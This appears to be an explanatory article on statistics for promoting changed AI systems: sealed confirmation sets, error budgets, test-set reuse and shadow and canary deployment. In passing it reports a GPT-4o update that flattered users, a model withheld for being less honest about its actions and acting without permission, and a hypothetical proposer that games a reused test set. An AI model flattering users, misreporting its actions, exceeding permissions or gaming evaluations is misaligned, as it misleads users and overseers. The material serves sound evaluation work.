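# Promoting a changed AI system: sealed confirmation sets, anytime-valid confidence sequences, and shadow and canary deployment

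## Deciding whether a changed AI system should replace the current one

People who run AI systems often retrain the model, reword its instructions, connect new tools or rewrite the code around it, and some systems now propose such changes to themselves. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the changed version, called the candidate, should replace the version in use, called the incumbent. Promotion means making the candidate the new incumbent. Evidence for a promotion can come from tests on tasks not used in making the change, and from trials on live traffic that have no consequences at first and gradually expand. Both need statistical methods that account for how often people check the results.

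### What can change

Code determines how ordinary software behaves, but an AI system's behaviour also depends on other parts. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an AI system as a configuration of six things: the code, the data, the definitions of the features computed from the data, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the prompt together with the logic that coordinates the model's work, and the environment in which everything runs. Because behaviour depends on all six, changing any one of them makes a new candidate.

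An AI system can deteriorate without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant in the spring of 2026 to three other changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 26 March, it shipped code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the code clear reasoning again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added a line capping the length of replies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Staff had tested the line for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations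 they ran. Only after users complained did they run a broader set, in which one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the line four days after adding it.

Changes that look beneficial alone can also cause problems when combined. In April 2025 OpenAI merged several such changes into one update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the changes together may have helped make the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The current system should therefore be compared with the exact combination of changes that would go live.

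### What counts as an improvement

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent that solves 80% of the tasks customers bring to it. Its engineers change the prompt, and the candidate solves 83%. These figures describe the two versions on all the tasks the shop wants the agent to handle, which is a different thing from a score on some test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write the performance of a system A as an expected score:

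V(A) = E[s(A, W)]

Here W is a task drawn at random from the population of intended tasks, together with any element of chance in the evaluation. The score s runs from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and E denotes the average over all such draws. The improvement of a candidate B over the incumbent A is the difference between two such averages:

Δ(B, A) = V(B) − V(A)

For the support agent, Δ is 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. In practice, the engineers can't observe V or Δ, so they have to estimate them from scores on a finite sample of tasks. The accuracy of these estimates is limited by how closely the sample resembles what customers ask.

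A paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, gives more detail than two totals. Both versions of the support agent solve the same 77% of tasks and fail on the same 14%. The candidate alone succeeds on 6%, and the incumbent alone on 3%. Only these discordant tasks carry information about which version is better, and the improvement is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The better version still leaves some customers worse off, since for every two who gain a solution, one loses a solution that the incumbent would have given.

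A false promotion is the promotion of a candidate whose Δ is zero or less, however well it scored on the test. Sun and colleagues also allow a stricter definition, in which the gain has to exceed a threshold that makes the switch worthwhile. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls the cases where Δ is negative "harmful". Promoting a candidate whose Δ is exactly zero still has drawbacks: customers have to get used to new behaviour, engineers give up a version whose faults they knew, and the log shows progress where there was none. The opposite error is to reject a real improvement. A decision rule should be judged on both errors, because a team could avoid every false promotion by never promoting anything.

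A changed system's average score may rise while its performance on a particular measure, such as safety or cost, gets worse. Before the test begins, operators can set a non-inferiority margin for each measure they want to protect. This margin is the largest loss on that measure they will tolerate. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI refused in September 2026 to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided but less honest about its own actions and more likely to proceed without permission.

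### Why "keep it if the score rose" fails

The simplest decision rule is to score both versions on a small set of test tasks and keep the changed version if it scores higher. ZayxShawn calls this rule nearly universal among self-evolving agents, systems that repeatedly propose changes to their own prompts, skills or code. A short calculation shows that the rule works badly.

If engineers compare the two versions of the support agent on 40 test tasks, a 9% disagreement rate means the versions will disagree on 3.6 tasks on average. If the candidate is only as good as the incumbent, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version, and chance decides the result. The scores will tie about 22% of the time, either because the disagreements cancel out or because there are none. The remaining 78% splits evenly, so the candidate has a 39% chance of scoring higher. If the engineers try 50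 such changes and keep those that score higher, they will keep about 20 changes that bring no improvement.

The same calculation applies to larger test sets and to candidates that are actually better or worse than the incumbent. The table gives the chance that a candidate outscores the incumbent when the two disagree on 9% of tasks.

| True change in performance | With 40 test tasks | With 400 test tasks |
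|---|---|---|
| 3 points worse | 18% | 2% |
| No change | 39% | 47% |
| 3 points better | 64% | 97% |

With 40 tasks, the rule rejects more than a third of changes that truly improve the system by 3 points and accepts nearly a fifth of those that make it 3 points worse. These errors are common because a 3-point change is only 1.2 tasks out of 40, while the difference between the two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.9 tasks.

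Testing on more tasks helps separate good changes from bad ones, but it doesn't filter out changes that have no effect. Ties are rare with 400 tasks, so a candidate that changes nothing wins slightly more often than it would with fewer tasks, and its chance of winning approaches one half as the set grows. This happens because the rule promotes a candidate that leads by even a single task. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in practice when a fivefold larger evaluation set reduced the false promotions of a keep-the-best rule only from 75 to 71 over 30 runs.

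How much this matters depends on how often a candidate is a real improvement. Suppose that one candidate in ten is truly 3 points better and the other nine change nothing. Out of 100 candidates, the rule with 40 tasks would promote about 6 of the good ones and 35 of the worthless ones. All of them would have scored higher than the current system, but about 85% of the promotions would be false.

A usable rule needs a known error rate. Alenezi calls a validation gate statistically sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ, which an operator might set at 5%. Keep-if-higher has no such level. Its error rate depends on the size of the test set and the amount of disagreement, and the engineers who use it generally don't calculate it.

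### Three sources of false promotion

Requiring stronger evidence is enough for a single comparison between one candidate and one incumbent, but development seldom involves just one comparison. Sun and colleagues identify three habits that produce false promotions even when each individual test is sound.

Engineers often pick the highest-scoring of several candidates. That candidate's score is likely to be partly luck, because a lucky candidate is more likely to come first. If the shop tries eight prompts on the 40 tasks and none is actually better than the incumbent, the chance that at least one scores higher is about 98%, assuming the eight results are independent. On average, the winner would appear nearly 7 points better than the incumbent purely because of noise.

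Operators also test many times. Suppose an operator has a sound gate that passes a worthless candidate only 5% of the time, and uses it on 50 worthless candidates over a year. The operator should expect two or three false promotions, and the chance of at least one is about 92% if the tests are independent. An error rate that is tolerable for one decision is therefore too high for a long series of them. To control this, the operator can fix an error budget, written alpha, and divide it among the tests. Alpha is the total probability of a false promotion that the operator will accept.

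Finally, engineers propose new candidates based on earlier results on the same data. This is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone training on the test. For example, the incumbent fails 8 of the 40 tasks. An engineer reads the transcripts of those failures, notices that three concern refunds on orders that arrived in separate parcels, and adds a paragraph about such orders to the prompt. The new version solves those three tasks and scores 35 instead of 32, a rise of 7.5 points. If such orders make up 1% of real customer questions, a paragraph that helps only with them can raise true performance by at most 1 point.

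The engineer did nothing foolish, and the paragraph may well be worth keeping, but the 7.5 points are not independent confirmation of the change, because the same tasks inspired it. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes the same problem in a project to recognise songs in live concert recordings. Meiklejohn imagines finding from the test results that the program confuses two particular songs, adding a feature to separate them, and running the test again. The test labels were never used in training, but they still changed the system through the decisions of the researcher, or of an AI agent that reads the evaluation report before it proposes the next candidate.

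The first two habits would cause trouble even if every round used fresh tasks, and standard corrections for the number of tests can deal with them. Those corrections assume that nobody used the test data to help choose the candidate, and the third habit breaks that assumption. One remedy is a sealed confirmation set, which consists of test tasks that nobody used to propose, tune or select the candidate, and whose results are not shared with whoever proposes changes.

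### The stages of a promotion

A careful operator puts a candidate through a sequence of stages, each of which settles a different question:

1. Development: does the change look promising on tasks that the engineers may read, rerun and learn from as often as they like?
2. Sealed confirmation: is the candidate, now frozen, better than the incumbent on tasks that had no influence on it?
3. Shadow deployment: how does the candidate cope with live inputs, while customers still receive only the incumbent's answers?
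4. Canary deployment: what happens when a small share of customers receives the candidate's answers and acts on them?
5. Full use: does the gain hold across all the traffic, including kinds of customers who hardly appeared in the canary?
6. Monitoring: is the promoted version still the right one to keep as conditions change?

The stages are ordered by how much harm a bad candidate could do. In the first three, it wastes some computing time. It reaches a few customers in the fourth, where the operator can still limit the damage by rolling back to the earlier version, and all customers in the fifth.

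Skipping a stage because the previous one went well is usually a mistake. A sealed set can establish that the support agent solves 3% more of last month's tasks, but it can't show how customers would react to what the agent writes. Shadow deployment runs the candidate on live messages, including unusual ones, but customers still see only the incumbent's replies, so the candidate's conversation ends after one turn. In a canary, real customers reply to the candidate. A team that checks the canary's results every morning and promotes the candidate on the first good one is testing many times, which raises the chance of a false positive. Anytime-valid statistics avoid this because they keep their stated error rate however often the team looks.

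A full set of stages also does not protect against a fault that none of them measures. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update with offline evaluations, expert testers, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. The scores were good and the users liked the update. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the scores and the users' response.

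A candidate that fails at any stage goes back to development, along with what the engineers learned from the failure. The tasks that revealed the failure then count as development data for later versions of that candidate. Passing every stage justifies promoting a candidate only for the conditions in which the operator tested it. Those conditions can change when customers start asking about a new product, or when the shop rewrites its refund policy so that a previously correct answer becomes wrong. This is drift, and, as Alenezi points out, it can carry a system out of the acceptable range even though nobody has changed any part of it. The old evidence eventually expires, meaning that it no longer justifies keeping the promoted version without new tests.

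## Confirmation sets kept sealed until the candidate is fixed

A final test on unused tasks can justify a promotion because the operator draws the tasks only after the engineers have finished the candidate.

Once the engineers stop changing the candidate, its true improvement over the incumbent, Δ, is fixed but unknown. If the operator then draws new tasks at random from the intended population and runs both versions on each, the differences in score are independent observations with mean Δ. This holds however the engineers found the candidate, even if they tried thousands of prompts, read every transcript, or left the search to an AI agent, because nobody could tailor the candidate to tasks that had not yet been drawn. A standard statistical test therefore keeps its stated error rate.

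The best of eight worthless prompts appeared nearly 7 points better than the incumbent on 40 development tasks, purely by luck. On fresh tasks its expected lead is zero, and a test at the 5% level would pass it at most 5% of the time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a more general case, in which a loop scores 99 worthless proposals on one development set and keeps each one that beats the current best. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the loop accepts about four proposals, and its final version appears better than the original by 2.5 times the standard deviation of a single score. That version's expected gain on fresh tasks is still zero.

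The tasks also have to be independent. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that several test cases from one user's session can make a result look more certain than it is. In such cases, the operator should sample whole sessions or customers, or use a method that accounts for the dependence.

Lonkar also divides data by who may use them and when. Development data are open to whoever proposes changes. Engineers use validation data to choose among designs, but repeated use makes the data unsuitable for a final test. Confirmation data, which Lonkar calls the audit partition, stay sealed until the operator has fixed the candidate, the comparison version, the measures, the margins and the analysis. The shop could write its eight prompts using the 40 development tasks, pick one using 300 validation tasks, and test it on 1,000 sealed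 tasks.

### How a seal breaks

Training data can leak into the test set even when the split looks clean. In Meiklejohn's song-recognition project, the two sets shared no rows, but each row held a pair of performances, so performance A could appear with B in a training row and with C in a test row. The same concert also existed as several recordings whose hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) could differ, so a search for identical files would have missed some copies. The support agent would have the same problem if a customer wrote in twice about one parcel and the split put the two messages in different sets.

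Files computed from test data are contaminated too. If an engineer picks a threshold by comparing results that include test outcomes, the threshold carries information about the test. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after discovering two faults, one of which was a leaking split. An earlier integrity check had passed because it compared a stored value with a recomputed one, and both came from the same contaminated calculation.

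Other breaches come from people or AI agents acting on what they have learned, like the engineer who wrote the refund paragraph after reading the failed tasks. After a disappointing result, an operator can also break the seal by lowering the pass mark, dropping the garbled messages because the candidate failed them, or changing when the agent hands a conversation to a human.

According to Meiklejohn, opening a set spoils it only for the claim and the line of candidates that the result influenced. The shop's engineers can still use opened tasks for debugging, or for an unrelated question that doesn't depend on any choices made after the opening. They can't restore the seal by starting a new code branch or asking a different AI agent to rerun the test, because the result has already shaped the candidate.

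### How operators keep it

Lonkar and Meiklejohn recommend similar routines. For the support agent, they would come to this:

1. Group related messages, and remove copies and near-copies of development tasks.
2. Freeze both versions and record a hash of each, covering the prompt, tools and settings, so that anyone can check later that neither changed.
3. Write down the measures, margins, scoring rules, grounds for excluding a task and statistical test before anyone sees a result.
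4. Hide the correct answers while the two versions run, and bring them in only for scoring.
5. Log which candidate ran on which tasks, which version of the scorer the operator used, and whether any result reached the people or programs that propose changes.

These records can't prove that nobody looked at the sealed tasks, but they let an outsider check the order of events. Sealing tasks also prevents the engineers from learning from them. The shop can hold back fewer tasks by testing on conversations that arrive after the freeze, which nobody could have used to build the candidate. If it wants to test another candidate on the same tasks, it needs the methods of the next section, because even a pass or fail result reveals something about the tasks.

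### Testing the support agent

Suppose the shop runs both versions of the support agent on 1,000 sealed tasks, and the results happen to match the true rates. Both versions solve 770 tasks and both fail 140. The candidate alone solves 60, and the incumbent alone solves 30.

The exact paired sign test uses only the 90 discordant tasks. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least 60 heads in 90 tosses:

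p = Σ C(90, k) / 2⁹⁰, summed from k = 60 to k = 90, ≈ 0.001

Here C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 90. A candidate no better than the incumbent would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in a thousand tests. At the 5% level, the test would detect a true 3-point gain slightly more than 90% of the time with 1,000 tasks, but only about 3% of the time with 40.

The p-value is valid only if the tasks are separate cases. If the 1,000 tasks were 500 tasks that each appeared twice, the shop would have only 30 independent wins and 15 losses, and p would rise to about 0.02.

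Hoeffding's inequality leads to a different answer from the same data. It applies to any independent scores within a known range, and here the difference on each task lies between −1 and 1. For n such differences, the chance that their average exceeds the true value by u or more is at most exp(−nu²/2). Setting this equal to an allowed error a, and solving for u, gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

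lower bound = average difference − √(2 ln(1/a) / n)

With an average of 0.03, a = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the amount to subtract is 0.077, so the bound is −4.7 points. At the same rates, the shop would need roughly 6,700 tasks to raise the bound to zero.

The two results don't conflict, because they use different information. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on every task and the differences are as noisy as possible. The support agent's versions disagree on only 9% of tasks, and the sign test uses this fact by ignoring the 910 ties, which add no noise. Some lower bounds, such as the empirical Bernstein bound that Lonkar mentions as a possible replacement, also use the observed variation.

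| Method | Lower bound with 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −4.7 points | about 6,700 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −1.3 points | about 1,700 |
| Normal approximation | +1.4 points | about 270 |

The normal approximation needs the fewest tasks, but it has no exact guarantee in small samples. The sign test is exact, but it needs right-or-wrong scores and shows only whether the candidate is better, not by how much. An operator who requires a minimum improvement or gives partial credit needs a lower bound on the improvement. An operator who has right-or-wrong scores and only needs to know whether the candidate is better would waste thousands of tasks by using Hoeffding's bound.

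### A rule for a series of candidates

Lonkar's adoption rule, Evidence-Governed Evolution, covers an unlimited series of candidates, each tested on its own fresh tasks. Before each test, the operator names at least one primary measure and sets a minimum improvement δ for it. The operator also lists the protected measures, each with a non-inferiority margin ε, and any mandatory checks, such as limits on tool permissions or spending. A candidate passes if:

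- the lower bound on its improvement reaches δ on at least one primary measure;
- the lower bound is no lower than −ε on every protected measure;
- it passes every mandatory check, whatever its scores.

The operator compares the candidate with the incumbent on primary measures and with a fixed reference version on protected measures. Replacing that reference requires its own test, because small losses could otherwise build up unnoticed.

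The minimum improvement, δ, excludes changes that are real but too small to matter. The support agent's lower bound, 1.4 points under the normal approximation, would satisfy a δ of 1 point but not 2, even though the observed gain was 3 points.

The error budget α has to last for the whole series, so each candidate gets a smaller share than the one before. For the j-th candidate, with R measures, Lonkar gives each test an error share of

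3α / (π² j² R)

and spends the same amount again on correcting for errors in the scorer. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, so the shares for testing add up to α/2 however many candidates follow, and the two halves together use exactly α. The chance of ever accepting a candidate that misses a required margin is then at most α. The operator can't reset the count after a rejection or a rollback, since that would spend the same budget twice.

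Later candidates get small shares of the budget but don't need much more evidence to pass. Suppose the shop has one measure and a perfect scorer, requires only that the candidate be better, and uses the sign test with a budget of 5%. It can then put the whole budget toward testing, which doubles the shares. The first candidate gets 3%, the fifth about 0.12% and the sixth about 0.08%. Any of the first five would pass with 60 wins and 30 losses, while the sixth would need 61 wins and 29 losses. If the shop planned for exactly 50 candidates and divided the budget equally, each would get 0.1%, and 60 wins and 30 losses would narrowly fail.

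The full rule needs far more tasks with Hoeffding bounds. Lonkar calculates the number needed per measure for three measures, an error budget of 5%, and a true improvement 10 points above the required minimum. Lonkar reserves half of those 10 points for uncertainty about the scorer. The first candidate needs 16,913 tasks, the tenth 31,650 and the hundredth 46,386, and checking the scorer takes about four times as many again. The hundredth candidate's share of the error budget is one ten-thousandth of the first's, but it needs less than three times as many tasks.

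Some of these tasks are avoidable. A candidate that breaches one protected margin can pass only if the test for that margin makes an error, so the operator can control false acceptances without dividing the error budget among the protected measures. Lonkar divides it anyway, so that all the bounds hold at once. With three measures, the first candidate then needs about a quarter more tasks.

Lonkar tested the rule in simulations but not on a real agent. With an accurate scorer, the rule accepted no harmful candidate in 3,000 series of ten. With 5,000 observations for each test and 5,000 more for checking the scorer, it also accepted only 53% of the good candidates, although each was 25 points better than the incumbent. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. Without the scorer check, the rule accepted all the good candidates even with 5,000 observations per test, so the check caused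 the rejections.

### Accept, reject or inconclusive

Under Lonkar's rule, the operator rejects a candidate if it fails a mandatory check or if the evidence shows that it misses a required margin. If the lower bound falls short but the data don't establish a loss, the result is inconclusive. The incumbent stays in use in both cases.

Suppose the shop also protects the share of replies that follow its refund policy, with a margin of 1 point. Of the 1,000 sealed tasks, only the candidate follows the policy on 8 and only the incumbent on 12, so the candidate is 0.4 points worse. The normal approximation gives bounds of 1.1 points worse and 0.3 points better. This range includes both a breach of the margin and an improvement, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 tasks and the same rates, the lower bound would be about 0.9 points worse, and the candidate would pass.

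If the first 1,000 tasks give a disappointing result, the shop can't just collect another 1,000. Lonkar permits more sampling only if the operator planned it beforehand or uses a method that stays valid under repeated checking. The log should still separate inconclusive results, which may mean only that the test was too small, from rejections, which give the engineers a reason to change the candidate.

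### Two gates in practice

In published experiments, gates have both passed bad changes and blocked good ones. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that diagnoses an agent's failures, has a language model write a repair, and tests the repair on held-out questions. Each of five runs used 50 questions to find and screen repairs and another 100 to confirm them, all from LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. An earlier run had shown why held-out questions were needed, as scores rose 18 points on the questions used for development but only 4 on held-out ones.

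The table compares the original agent with each run's final version on the 100 held-out questions. Nakajima's p-values come from the exact McNemar test, a two-sided paired sign test.

| Run | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wins | Losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Seed 11 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| Seed 23 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| Seed 5 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
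| Seed 101 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

All five runs ended higher, but only two results are significant on their own, and only seed 5's remains significant after correcting for five tests. Even that result needs caution, because the loop used the same 100 questions for each of the four promotions in that run. The questions were held out when repairs were written, but they weren't sealed for the whole series.

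The gate was also lenient, promoting any candidate whose held-out score didn't fall, even if it only tied. If a candidate is only as good as the current version and the two disagree on about 12 questions in 100, such a gate promotes it roughly 56% of the time. Of the 44 repairs the language model wrote, 16 were tested on the held-out questions and 14 of those passed. In the run with seed 101, the loop promoted six candidates and finished 1 point above its starting score. Nakajima blames the zero threshold and proposes a stricter one, along with a rule for stopping once the gains level off.

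In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter gate and had the opposite problem. They kept a language model fixed and generated 288 changes to its harness (the prompts and code around it) for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks. They used four separate groups of tasks, each with 48 for validation and 56 for a later audit. To pass validation, a candidate had to show, with allowance for chance, a gain of at least 5 points from tasks the current version failed. It also had to keep losses on previously solved tasks below 50%.

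Only 2 of the 288 candidates passed. Cai and colleagues then ran every valid candidate three times on the audit tasks, and 95 met the targets on average, including the 2 that had passed. Some of the 95 probably met them by luck, since the audit count made no allowance for chance. But at least one of the other 93 was a real improvement on the audit tasks. It had newly solved 7 of its 48 validation tasks, a gain of 14.6 points, but the lower bound on that gain was only 3.8 points. It succeeded in 89 of its 168 audit runs, compared with 56 of 168 for the current version. Cai and colleagues put its overall gain on the audit tasks at no less than 5.5 points, after allowing for having picked three candidates for closer study.

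This candidate failed because the validation set was small. The operator's 5% error budget covered three bounds for each of four candidates, which left about 0.4% for each bound. At that level, a candidate had to solve 9 new tasks out of 48, an observed gain of nearly 19 points, for its lower bound to reach the stated minimum gain of 5 points.

### How often researchers use unused tasks

Chen and colleagues examined how common such tests are in research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are meant to become better at improving themselves. They searched preprints up to 17 October 2026 for the phrase or a close variant and found 90 studies that described their own systems this way. Of these, 54 (60%) reported results on tasks that played no part in selection. Fourteen also used the evaluation tasks for selection, for example to choose which version to report. Five used held-out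 tasks for only part of their main result, eight didn't state how the tasks were separated, and nine reported no test beyond the development tasks. Only 17 of the 90 studies used a promotion rule that allowed for noise.

Fewer still, twenty studies (22%), checked whether the improvement process would work again by running all of it at least twice and auditing the outcomes. A sealed test showing that one candidate is better doesn't establish whether another run from the same starting point would also produce a better one.

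The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and people reviewed only part of it. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items, and a third reader, who did not know which answers were whose, agreed with the human on 174 of them. In the corrected sample, 22 studies described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% audited two or more reruns.

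## Using the same confirmation set more than once

Making sealed tasks takes a lot of work, because somebody has to collect real messages, work out the right answers and check them. A team that writes a new candidate every week can't gather 1,000 fresh tasks each time, and hospitals often have even less data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) took up this problem in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration had become interested in letting makers of medical software update it after release. The obvious way to reduce the work is to test the second candidate on the same set as the first, and to tell the engineers only whether each candidate passed.

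### What a yes-or-no verdict gives away

Whether a candidate passes depends partly on how good it is and partly on which tasks happen to be in the set. Engineers who build on changes that passed and drop changes that failed are therefore fitting later candidates to those particular tasks, even if they never see any of them.

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who did this on purpose. The model predicted a yes-or-no outcome from 100 variables, only six of which mattered. The initial model was already the best possible, so no change could improve it. The developer proposed 50 changes, altering the weight on one irrelevant variable at a time and continuing in the same direction after each approval. Each change was tested on the same 100 cases, and the developer learned only whether it passed. With each test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one bad change approved in 75% of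 the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Small chance gains can also add up. Suppose verdicts have led the shop's engineers to 16 wording changes that make no difference to customers in general, but that each happen to raise the score on the sealed set by one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If the effects are independent and additive, a candidate with all 16 changes leads by 16 times that amount, while the standard error of its total lead is only √16 = 4 times that amount. This worthless candidate is therefore four standard errors ahead. Under the assumptions of a standard test, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

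Sun and colleagues use a version of this trick in a proof. They imagine a proposer who hides a neutral change inside each real improvement, notes which ones the operator promotes, and then submits all the promoted neutral changes together. For the threshold rules they study, the operator can stop this proposer only by demanding more evidence as promotions accumulate.

### Adding noise and withholding scores

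*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed placing a program between the analyst and the sealed data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program computes it on both the development and sealed data. If the two scores agree to within a threshold, the program returns the development score, which the analyst could have computed alone. Otherwise, it returns the sealed score with random noise added, and uses up one of a limited number of such answers. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out the sealed score by observing when the answers switch between the two scores.

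*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) covers competitions in which contestants submit repeatedly to one leaderboard. Its rule releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 83%, a contestant whose submission scores 83.4% sees only the old 83%. With this margin, a leaderboard that starts at 80% can rise at most 20 times, which limits how much contestants can learn from it.

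According to Feng and colleagues, both kinds of method give meaningful guarantees only with test sets that are too large for many applications, and the noise can also be very large. An operator who only has to decide whether to promote a system can release less information than a score.

### Counting every possible candidate

When each test returns only yes or no, Feng and colleagues treat the candidates as a tree. The developer's first candidate doesn't depend on the test set. The second depends on one verdict, so there are two possible second candidates, then four possible third ones, and so on. Over 15 tests, the tree contains 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible candidates, although the developer will submit only 15. If the operator divides the error budget equally among all 32,767, the guarantee holds whichever path the developer takes. But with a 5% budget, each test is then allowed an error probability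 of only about 1.5 in a million.

This equal division, a Bonferroni correction, wastes most of the budget on candidates that nobody will ever submit. The operator can instead give larger shares to the more likely paths and reuse the share of each approved change for later tests. Reusing a share is safe because the budget limits the chance of making at least one error. If the approved change was good, approving it wasn't an error, so its share is still available. If it was bad, an error has already happened, and further errors don't affect that chance.

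Chance also tends to help or hurt successive versions of a model on the same cases, so testing two of them adds less risk than testing two unrelated models. Feng and colleagues offer two methods that use this. The first adjusts the pass marks for correlation within each run of failures that follows an approval. In the second, the developer writes down the planned updates before testing starts, and the tests gain power if the actual updates resemble them.

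In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, the equal division approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, the first correlation method to 5 and the second to 5.5. The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 under the second correlation method and 0.75 under the equal division. All the methods kept the hostile developer's chance of success to the intended 10%. On intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerous falls in blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

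### How REUSE divides the error budget

Sun and colleagues apply the same counting idea to systems that propose changes to themselves, sometimes several at a time. Their method, REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), rests on two assumptions:

1. The operator drew the evaluation tasks at random from the intended population, independently of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in the search.
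2. The evaluation tasks influence later candidates only through earlier promotion decisions.

The second assumption is easy to break. If the shop's operator reports that a candidate scored 83.1%, or mentions that it failed on refunds, the engineers learn more than the decision.

In each round, the engineers or the AI agent proposing changes submit K candidates. The operator runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and compares them with the exact paired sign test. If several candidates pass, the operator promotes the one with the largest observed gain. The operator announces only which candidate won, or that none did.

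To set the pass mark at round t, the operator counts the possible histories of the earlier rounds. If there have been p promotions, they could have happened in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, which makes C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. Once the search's random choices and development data are fixed, each history determines the incumbent and the next candidates without reference to the evaluation tasks. An ordinary test between that incumbent and any one of those candidates is therefore valid, and the operator's actual comparison is one of these tests.

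The error share for each comparison is

δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The first fraction spreads the budget over rounds, and the second spreads it over the number of promotions so far. The divisor accounts for all the histories, with an extra factor of K for the current round's candidates. Summed over every possible comparison, the shares total at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

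Suppose the shop is at round 10 after two promotions, with one candidate per round. There are C(9, 2) = 36 possible histories, so the share is

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36) ≈ 0.00000105

or about one in a million. Half of it goes to the sign test, and the rest pays for a lower bound on the size of the gain, which feeds a running total of certified improvement.

The normal approximation gives the number of tasks the shop would need. Over n tasks, the candidate's expected lead is 0.03n, and the standard deviation of the lead is about √(0.09n) if the versions are equally good. For an even chance of promotion, the expected lead has to equal the pass mark, which is z standard deviations, so n = 100z². For a single test at the 5% level, z is 1.645, which gives the earlier figure of about 270 tasks. At a level of half of one in a million, z is 4.88 and the shop would need about 2,400. The table repeats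 the calculation at other points in a search.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Error share | Tasks for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | about 620 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 720 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 4,400 | about 1,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 1 in 950,000 | about 2,400 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.9 million | 1 in 4 trillion | about 5,400 |

As with Lonkar's rule, the error share falls much faster than the number of tasks rises. Even so, the support agent's earlier result (p-value about 0.001) would pass at round 1 but fail at round 2 after a promotion.

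Testing several candidates per round also requires more tasks. With eight candidates instead of one, the share at round 10 after two promotions shrinks by a factor of 8³ = 512, and the shop would need about 3,600 tasks instead of 2,400. The shop can avoid this by using development data to choose one candidate and testing only that one on the sealed set.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other promotion rules on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. They simplified the task to telling one forest type from the other six. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional machine-learning program. Each rule had 30 runs with a reused set of 2,000 examples and 30 more with 10,000. The researchers measured every promotion on another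 50,000 examples, which none of the rules could use, and called it false if the measured gain was zero or negative.

The first five rules in the table promote any candidate that scores higher than the current system. They differ mainly in how they choose which earlier version to modify, and four of them imitate published self-improving systems. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides 5% equally among the 1,600 possible tests in a run. The table gives false promotions out of all promotions, pooled over the 30 runs, and the average final improvement over the starting system.

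| Rule | False / all, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False / all, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points | 71 / 426 | 7.19 points |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 62 / 376 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 18 / 217 | 4.03 |
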